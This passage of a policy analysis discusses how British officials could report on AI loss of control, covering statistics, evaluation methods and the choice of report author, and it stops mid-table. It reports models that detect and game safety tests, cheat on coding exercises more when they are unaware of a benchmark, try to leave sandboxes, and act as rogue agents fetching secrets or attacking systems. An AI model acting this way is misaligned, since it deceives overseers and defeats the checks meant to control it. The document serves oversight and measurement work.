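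Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

The faster rate is based on less than a year of data. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the rate should fall again once that backlog is cleared. The curve's shape could also be an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As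 Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the sample of code is small.

Loss also does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this objection for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on an index that combines many capability tests.

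| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A government limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The two kinds of measure also diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

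Loss can fall because a developer spends more on computing or because it finds better methods. To measure training efficiency alone, an assessor has to set a fixed target and record how much computing is needed to reach it. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun does this for a small language model. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anyone can check the result, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

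Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On that figure, the testing programme in S. 2938 would not have covered those models.

### The four precursor skills

The ControlAI draft would require the minister to list four "precursor skills", on the theory that a system that improves at them is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft defines the skills but includes no method for testing them.

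| Skill | A possible test | Who could run it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Break into practice networks of increasing difficulty | AISI | An excellent hacking system may be poor at everything else |
| Manipulating people | Persuade volunteers to do something harmless that they had refused to do | AISI and universities | People may resist much harder when an act is dangerous |
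| Acquiring money | Earn a profit from a small, supervised account in a fixed time | AISI with a financial regulator | One lucky trade could look like skill |
| Developing high-risk technology | Guide people through harmless laboratory work that resembles weapon-making | AISI with government laboratories | Success at a substitute task may not carry over to a weapon |

Some of the draft's details would affect the choice of test. The draft defines manipulation as getting people to take seriously harmful actions, and it excludes expressing opinions protected by human-rights law. An experiment showing only that a chatbot could change people's views on tax would therefore be weak evidence of manipulation. The draft also treats a person who merely follows the AI's instructions as having no real part in the work, so a trial in which novices made something difficult under AI guidance could count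 as evidence that the AI itself had the skill.

Acquiring money is the least well defined. The AI must obtain enough to buy infrastructure, services or staff, but that could mean a few pounds to rent a server or billions to build a data centre, so a minister would need to name an amount. Reporting the four results separately would also make sense, since an average could hide a system that was dangerous in only one way.

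### Why good tests disagree

OpenAI's evidence is mixed. Its staff had been giving models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could produce a similar burst of discoveries as early as 2027. But in October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

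Mathematics may suit AI better than AI research does, because a proof is either right or wrong and a model can look for one without running an experiment. Pachocki accepts that AI research relies more on experiments, but adds that people in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

Respondents to a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview disagreed about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software. Four of the 18 thought it could (METR, 2026). METR considers such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of research speed.

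Cost also matters when assessing progress. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to try to improve the NanoGPT record. The best agents were better value than people only up to budgets of about $3,300. The contest's maintainer estimated that the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, though many were not very original. METR published these results in July, and newer models may do better.

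AI can improve quickly and still be worse than a competent employee. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it studied in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* An official summary should give the level of capability and the rate of improvement separately, and say which kinds of work the evidence covers. For late 2026, a fair summary would be that AI is speeding up research that has clear measures of success, but people still have to choose many of the questions and judge the answers.

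### Setting thresholds in advance

If officials decide what counts as alarming only after they see the results, they can always find a reason to wait. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit in advance and not cross it until they can monitor AI well enough. A government could start with a weaker rule that requires the minister to explain what has changed when a threshold is crossed.

Thresholds need precise wording, because even specialists with access to the evidence can argue over whether one has been crossed. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

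A better threshold would specify the measure, the value and the response. For example, if agents at two developers completed 50% of all research tasks lasting four to eight hours, the minister would have to publish a new assessment within 30 days. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of such tasks in October, up from 13% in March. At that pace, they would reach 50% in about March 2027.

Developers might then change how they classify tasks, or train models to do well on the measure. Kaplan raises a similar concern about loss. AISI could guard against this by keeping some of its tests secret and checking a sample of each developer's tasks. The ControlAI draft also includes a sensible safeguard, under which passing a threshold would be evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that a skill had improved.

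### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, on 29 November 2026. They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if nothing changed.

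Even without full automation, AI could produce more code and experiments than people can check. Developers would then have to let other AI systems do the checking, and errors those systems miss could affect later models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about new abilities late.

The directors called their main conclusion "highly uncertain". They did not know whether AI would eventually build better versions of itself without people, or how soon progress might speed up. A shortage of computing power or new data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures came from the developers.

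Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request. The same day, he announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wanted developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. AISI would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. He did not announce a regular report to Parliament.

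The letter arrived three days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits both events with changing Burnham's mind. Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, but the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced the company.

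An unscheduled warning has advantages. AISI could write when it thought the evidence had changed, and a short letter from specialists got the prime minister's attention. A fixed timetable can be too slow. Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, the full interval between two of Sobel's reports. In 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an early update to the International AI Safety Report because a single annual report could not keep up.

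When no warning letter arrives, Parliament cannot tell whether the risk is low or officials sent a private warning that the prime minister chose not to publish. A scheduled report would also make AISI report figures again even when they had become less alarming, which a warning letter can leave out. The two work best together, with a report every six months and a duty to publish sooner if an indicator crosses its threshold.

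### Forecasts that can be scored

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI "could" outpace control. One reader might take this to mean a 5% chance and another 60%. Structured expert forecasting makes such differences visible. Officials choose experts who disagree and write a question with a clear deadline and a way to settle it. Each expert privately gives a probability and the reasons for it, reads the others' reasons without names attached, and then gives a final probability.

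The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average if it happens in 2 cases out of 10 |
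|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The last column shows why forecasters do best by giving their honest estimates. If events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% will get the best average score. A single result is weak evidence of skill, because when the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 5% scores better than one who said 20%, even if 20% was the right estimate. Officials would need dozens of settled questions before they could say much about a panel's skill, so each report should include several short-term questions.

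Assessors also need to decide in advance what evidence will settle each question. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, which makes that forecast look too low. But METR's range began at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, so his forecast may still have been right.

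Critics think expert panels' forecasts of superintelligence are too weak for an official report. A panel can build a track record on test scores but not on superintelligence, which has never happened. Forecasts also vary widely. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model in which AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032, while thezvi wrote in November that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. If five experts say 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 21%. Neither figure is a view the panel shares, but a newspaper would probably still report it as the government's estimate.

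Supporters of including a probability estimate reply that a government acts on some view of how likely a danger is whenever it decides whether to spend money on it. Leaving out the number, they argue, only stops Parliament from questioning that view. British intelligence analysts already attach percentages to words such as "likely" when their evidence is incomplete.

The supporters are right about short-term questions. A minister can give a probability that OpenAI's agents will complete half of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of March 2027, and can be held to it once the result is known. The critics' objection to a single official figure for the arrival of superintelligence is sound, but it does not justify leaving the subject out. The minister should publish all the panel members' estimates, label them as opinion, and say which part of the range the government is using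 for its own plans.

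## Making one report comparable with the next

Readers will compare the figures in a second report with those in the first. A figure can change because AI has changed. It can also change because people have become better at noticing incidents, because testers have switched to a different test, or by chance. A real change can also stay hidden, for instance when every new model gets full marks on an old test.

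### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose AISI runs a model 300 times and the model never tries to leave its sandbox. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which for 300 runs is about 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the formula for the number of clean runs needed to show that a rate is below a chosen level, ε:

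n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 299,600 |

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions the rule of three, a shortcut doctors use for complications they have not yet seen. Dividing three by the number of patients treated gives a rough upper limit on the complication rate.

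A model that fails once in 200 runs on average would get through 300 runs without a failure about 22% of the time. One report might therefore record no failures and the next record two, even though the model's underlying failure rate had not changed.

Very low failure rates matter because companies run their models so often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use makes improbable events eventually certain. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and failed dangerously in one of every 100,000, they would fail dangerously ten times a day on average.

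The 300 runs are also unlikely to be independent. Testers often repeat a few exercises many times, and a model that handles an exercise safely once will probably do so again. If testers run 30 exercises ten times each, and runs of the same exercise have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give only about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent runs. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 5%.

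Even 300,000 independent runs would only show how the model behaves in situations like those tested. Real users write stranger instructions and sometimes try to break the safeguards, which can make failures far more common. A report should therefore include more than the phrase "no failures". It could state that the model did not fail in 300 runs, that this puts the failure rate below about 1% for similar exercises, and how those exercises differ from ordinary use.

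### Small numbers of incidents

The number of serious incidents a government records can more than double from one report to the next by chance. In a hypothetical case, a government records four incidents in one half-year and nine in the next. If the true rate had not changed, each of the 13 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either period, like 13 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, would happen about 27% of the time.

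| First half-year | Second half-year | Chance of a difference this large if the true rate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 | 27% |
| 4 | 13 | 5% |
| 8 | 18 | 8% |
| 40 | 90 | Less than 0.01% |

The calculation can also miss a real change. If the true rate doubled from four to eight, comparing two half-years would usually fail to show it. Two-year totals would be steadier but would take longer to show a change. Officials should use both half-yearly figures and two-year totals, and avoid calling a rise from four to nine a trend or dismissing it as noise.

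Real incidents also come in clusters, so chance can produce even larger swings than the table suggests. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, one outside testing firm, Irregular, was responsible for the accidental internet access behind three of Anthropic's incidents and another at OpenAI. Officials who treated those as four independent events would overestimate how much they had learned about the models. Officials should list each cause and how many incidents it produced.

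Test results are also hard to compare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-5.5 ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports two successes, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded six times out of ten, but two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as three versus six in about 37% of such comparisons.

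A report that tracks many indicators is more likely to raise false alarms. If it tracks 20 unrelated indicators, and officials highlight any change that would happen by chance only 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that they will highlight at least one even if nothing has really changed. Officials should name the few most important indicators before they collect the data.

### Changes in what people report

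In another invented case, ten incidents occur in each half-year. Companies report 40% of them in the first half and 80% in the second, perhaps because a new law requires reporting. The official count doubles from four to eight while the true number stays the same. Britain may soon have this problem, because the government is considering how companies could report near misses. A minister who introduced such a rule should warn readers in advance that the count will probably rise.

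Officials can estimate the reporting rate by comparing developers' reports with a separate search. Suppose developers report eight incidents, AISI finds ten by searching records itself, and four appear on both lists. Developers reported four of AISI's ten, or 40%, so their eight reports suggest a true total of about 20. The method assumes that AISI is no more likely to find an incident that developers reported than one they didn't. In practice both will tend to find the obvious incidents, so 20 would probably be too low.

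Better detection has the same effect as better reporting. UK AISI revised its automatic cheating monitor several times, tested it on known examples to see how many it missed, and describes its counts as lower limits. If a monitor catches 80% of known examples and finds eight new ones, the true number is probably about ten. When officials adopt a better monitor, they should also run it on stored records from earlier periods.

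Some incidents are discovered only weeks or months after they happen, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted in August 2026, and may be left out of the report for that period. The most recent half-year will therefore look safer than it was. Reports need to record both the date each incident happened and the date someone discovered it. Officials can then compare what they knew about each period after the same amount of time, and publish corrected totals for earlier periods beside the original ones.

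### Models that recognise tests

Newer models are better at recognising that someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. This makes one year's results harder to compare with the next, because the awareness may not change results by the same amount each year. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would pick out the test about 89% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

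People usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching, and there is some evidence for this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being in a test, and that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

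OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed its purpose correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference.

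The matching between tests and real work was approximate, and six models is a small sample. Still, officials can't correct for awareness by assuming every model is a little worse than its score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

A new model version can make even that kind of comparison unreliable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that measured how often two versions of Anthropic's Fable cheated on a coding exercise, with and without an opening sentence saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

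| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A report based on the version with the sentence would show cheating falling by 46 points from one model to the next, compared with 23 points without it. Half of the apparent improvement could therefore have been a change in how the model reacted to being tested, though the findings come from one exercise and peralice calls them very tentative.

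Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test, and an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic accepts that this may happen more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

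Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of awareness beside each test result. But in their study, questions chosen for one model could underestimate another's awareness by up to 0.08, while the two newest OpenAI models they tested differed by only 0.03 on the same scale. The source of the "real" transcripts could also change the models' ranking. Officials should keep the transcripts from each round so that their successors can repeat the measurement.

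More realistic tests would help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take recent conversations with real users, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. A government without access to private conversations could use public ones. OpenAI gave five successive models the same set of roughly 100,000 public conversations and checked their replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. A fixed set makes the models easy to compare, but people's use of AI changes, so old conversations may not reveal new kinds of failure. Agents are harder to test this way, because a model may detect that the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

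### Tests that become too easy

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models score close to the highest result anyone has achieved and their scores are too similar to tell apart. They compared the top five models on each of 60 widely used language tests, using this index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

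An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For example, scores of 95% and 93% on a hypothetical 400-question test would give an index of about 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. Of the 60 real tests, 29 had high or very high saturation.

Secret questions are only a partial remedy. They stop developers from training a model on the answers, but Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation among private tests than public ones. That finding is weak because they studied only four private tests. Larger tests and tests written by experts lasted longer. The researchers recommend refreshing questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a test.

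One of AISI's series of test results has already reached its ceiling. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old and new models. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but without it they succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can manage. A periodic report should publish one result with the fixed limit, to show the trend, and another with a much larger token budget, to show what the best model can do now.

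Before retiring a test, officials should use the old and new versions side by side. In this invented example, the second report introduces a harder test:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 92% | 30% |
| Newer model | 97% | 55% |

The older model scores 30% when retested on the new test, so the newer model's 55% is an improvement, which the old test barely showed. Without that retest, a reader who saw 92% in the first report and 55% in the second would think AI had become worse.

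Retesting can also separate changes in the model from changes in the testers. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that the time its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen about 40-fold between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If the staff had also become more skilled, the safeguards had improved by more than the 40-fold figure suggests. Having the same people attack an older model again would show how much their skill had changed.

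A model's name is not enough to identify it. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied a newer version under the same name, which became the first model to complete both attack simulations AISI then had. Officials should record the exact version, the tools it could use and its token budget. They also need developers to keep old versions available for testing. Downloadable models make good reference points because a government can keep its own copy.

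After AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, most testing resumed with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, so scores from before and after the pause are not directly comparable. If a new model scores lower, the limits may be the reason. Running an older model under the same limits would help show whether they are.

Trend estimates need the same treatment as individual scores. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over six months, the first rate would multiply task length by about 1.7 and the second by about 2.4. AISI regards the change as a real acceleration, and leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even so, a periodic report should show the earlier estimate recalculated with the newer data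 and method.

### When to publish

Evidence ages while officials write, check and print a report. If they stop collecting it on 31 January and publish on 31 March, the newest evidence is two months old on release and eight months old when the next report appears on 30 September. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, AI could by then complete tasks more than three times as long as those in the report Parliament had been relying on. With annual reports and the same two-month gap, the evidence would be 14 months old when the next report appeared, and the tasks nearly eight times as long.

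Officials could shorten the gap between the cut-off date and publication, but they need time to check figures and remove secrets. A brief note published with the report could list important events since the cut-off without changing the figures.

Some proposals add reports triggered by events. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a US government project to build AGI and recommends that technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter; after a set increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods; and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Reports triggered by a new capability depend on somebody testing for it, and would miss a gradual change that never crossed a threshold.

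Reports after serious incidents depend on a definition of "serious", which can take years to agree on. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Reports prompted by incidents are also a poor basis for measuring trends, because they appear only after something has gone wrong. An unusually bad half-year is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody fixes anything, so a minister could credit a new policy with an improvement that was due to chance. If a government combines scheduled and emergency reports, it should draw trends only from the scheduled ones. An emergency report should cover the event itself and not delay the next scheduled report.

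### Measures that do not exist yet

Khan's more basic objection is that, as of June 2026, there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so a duty to monitor them could not bind anyone until somebody developed one. Khan was criticizing an OpenAI plan for federal AI law, but the objection also applies to Sobel's clause.

OpenAI's plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, develop the missing measures with developers, researchers and security agencies. A legal duty could give such a body a reason to start and a deadline for showing some results. Khan worries that developers would shape the measures used to judge them, and wants the government to publish the methods and have the final say.

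Measurement has improved since June. By October METR had estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, though the range was wide and there was no general agreement on the method. METR did this without a statutory duty, which suggests that access to a developer's data matters at least as much as a legal deadline. A duty can also exist for years without producing a settled definition, as has happened under the American law on cyber incidents.

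Khan's objection is a good reason not to attach penalties or automatic shutdowns to the first measures, but a weaker reason to delay reporting. The first report could label its measures provisional and explain the disagreements. If officials also kept the underlying data, they could recalculate the early figures with better methods later.

### Wording likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An official might also put the chance that a new model will escape its sandbox at 50%, but with low confidence, because nobody has tested the model much. If the report used one phrase for both judgements, readers could not tell whether "low" meant that the event was unlikely or that the evidence was poor.

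A few rules would keep the wording comparable:

- Give the event, the place and the deadline before the probability. "AI could cause a serious incident" is true in every report and cannot show a change.
- Print a percentage beside each word. On the British analysts' scale, 56% and 74% are both "likely", so a rise from one to the other would not change the word. The lowest band covers everything up to about 5%, which is far too broad for catastrophes.
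- State confidence in a separate sentence, with the reason for it and the evidence that would change it.
- When a probability changes, say whether the cause was a change in AI, new evidence about earlier events or a new method.
- State the conditions of a test with its result. AISI does this when it specifies the token limit, the success rate and the kind of task for which its estimate holds.

Suppose officials estimate in March, with low confidence, that a particular event has a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, and in September they give the same estimate with high confidence. The probability is the same, but they have learned a good deal. If they had instead raised the estimate to 60% after finding old incidents in stored records, they should say in the September report that the danger had probably been higher in March than they thought.

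## Who writes the report, what they can see and what happens to it

Careful wording and stable methods are of little use if the authors never see the evidence or someone removes their findings before publication. New clause 12 names a minister as the author but does not specify what evidence the minister can access, what can be kept secret or what response the report requires.

### Choosing an author

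A ministry is the obvious author because a minister can commit the government to a view, answer for it in Parliament and tell other departments to contribute. But the same ministers also promote AI, which gives them a conflict of interest. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to MPs on 12 October, announced new safety measures and promised to keep the UK "at the forefront of AI innovation". The 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, an extra £140 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

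A minister who tells Parliament that AI has become harder to control also casts doubt on an industry that the government is paying to expand. Funding both the industry and the assessment of its risks is not improper, but it will probably make the report milder. For example, "we do not know whether people could stop this system" might become "work on this question continues".

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the models itself, so it would write the best-informed report on loss of control. But it has conflicts of its own. Companies submit their models voluntarily, so a company that received a harsh report might not submit its next model. AISI would also have to report on itself, because an agent in one of its exercises attacked a real software project in July 2026. As part of the government, AISI does not fully control what it publishes. Its November warning to the prime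 minister became public because the Prime Minister's Office asked for it.

Several peers tried to give AISI a basis in law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq links Lord Tarassenko's three amendments to the attack on Hugging Face. The UK Parliament list of amendments includes a clause proposed by Lord Clement-Jones and titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Such powers would help the body writing the report get access to information, but to be independent it also needs a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, a budget set for several years and a right to publish.

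Enforcement powers could even make AISI a worse author, because if a model it had approved escaped, AISI would have to criticise its own decision to report honestly on the incident. Britain avoids this problem in aviation by keeping air accident investigators separate from the regulator that licenses aircraft and airlines. The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. That unit could also investigate AISI's own incidents, provided it did not answer to AISI.

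An intelligence body, such as MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre, has practice in expressing uncertainty, but it would know more about hostile states than about models that misbehave without any enemy involved. Putting an intelligence body's name on a public document also has a bad precedent. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler's review found in 2004 that the dossier had not made clear how limited the intelligence was, and that the committee's name had led readers to give the dossier more weight than the intelligence justified.

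An independent panel has the least reason to please ministers or companies. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has forecast the UK's public finances since 2010, shows that a panel can keep to a six-monthly timetable. The law requires it to produce at least two forecasts for each financial year and entitles it to any government information it reasonably needs. Ministers can still announce major policies without its forecast, as the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, did with large tax cuts in September 2022, although the office had offered to prepare one. The absence was at least obvious, and investors and MPs complained immediately.

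| Author | Main advantage | Main weakness | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Can commit the government and answer in Parliament | Also promotes AI | The published text is milder than the specialists' draft |
| AISI | Tests the models itself | Needs the companies' goodwill | Companies that refuse access go unnamed |
| Intelligence body | Has secret evidence about hostile groups | Knows less about accidents and misaligned models | Loss of control gets a page and foreign states get twenty |
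| Independent panel | Has little reason to please anyone | Depends on others for data | Seats stay empty, or ministers act before it reports |

Splitting the work would probably be best. AISI would publish the technical findings in its own name, with a contribution from the intelligence agencies on hostile use. The minister would then state the government's judgement and explain any disagreement with AISI, and a small panel would comment on both. If the minister softened a finding, readers could see this by comparing the two published documents. The split would take longer than having a single author, which matters in a six-month cycle.

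### What the British government can compel

Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. In the same statement, he described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's pre-release access to models. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, ministers could still lose this access because they have to negotiate for it.

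When Narayan first announced that the government was considering changes to the Bill, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the changes placed no obligation on AI developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. The government proposed its AI clause a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper, ministers will settle much of the detail in later regulations, after consulting industry.

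The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Miller, an employee of the company HelmGuard, objects in the opinion article *Cyber security* that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Suppose two water companies each let an agent adjust their pumps, and both agents cut off a town. One company was monitoring its agent and saw it ignore an order to stop, so that company has clearly lost control. The other never monitored its agent, so on a literal reading it might fall outside the test. A court might well decide that having no oversight counts as losing it, but the regulations should make this explicit.

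MPs debated the clause on 24 November. Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and according to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. That exchange will be little help to an official who has to decide whether an incident qualifies.

The clause also depends on an incident having happened. Miller reports that one of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems and that the company's defences stopped it. A company in that position would decide for itself whether to tell anyone. American agencies published a broader definition in October 2026, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. They count any significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's controls as a control incident, and they define a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable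 or imminent risk of one. HelmGuard's case would be at least a near miss. The American guide is voluntary, so it creates no duty to report, but British regulations could use its definition.

A British report would need to change one part of that definition. If an attacker plants a hidden instruction that makes an agent misbehave, the American agencies don't count the event as a control incident, because they treat the agent as having followed instructions. The distinction helps identify causes, but a government that collected only control incidents would miss agents that criminals had hijacked.

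Critics disagree about whether the British clause reaches developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller thinks the clause is too narrow and Smith too broad. Both could be right, because a minister might have wide powers over a developer whose model had caused an incident at a power station, but none while that developer was training its next model. Information about the next model is often more valuable to a six-monthly report than information about the incident.

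The June proposal to pass details of AI incidents to AISI within 72 hours would have helped with the simpler problem of linking related incidents. AISI might notice, for example, that a hospital and a port had reported the same odd behaviour by the same model. But the response team can pass on only what it receives, and a victim may not know AI was involved.

### What other laws make developers disclose

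California, New York and the European Union all require developers to disclose more than Britain does.

| Law | What developers must send to officials | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
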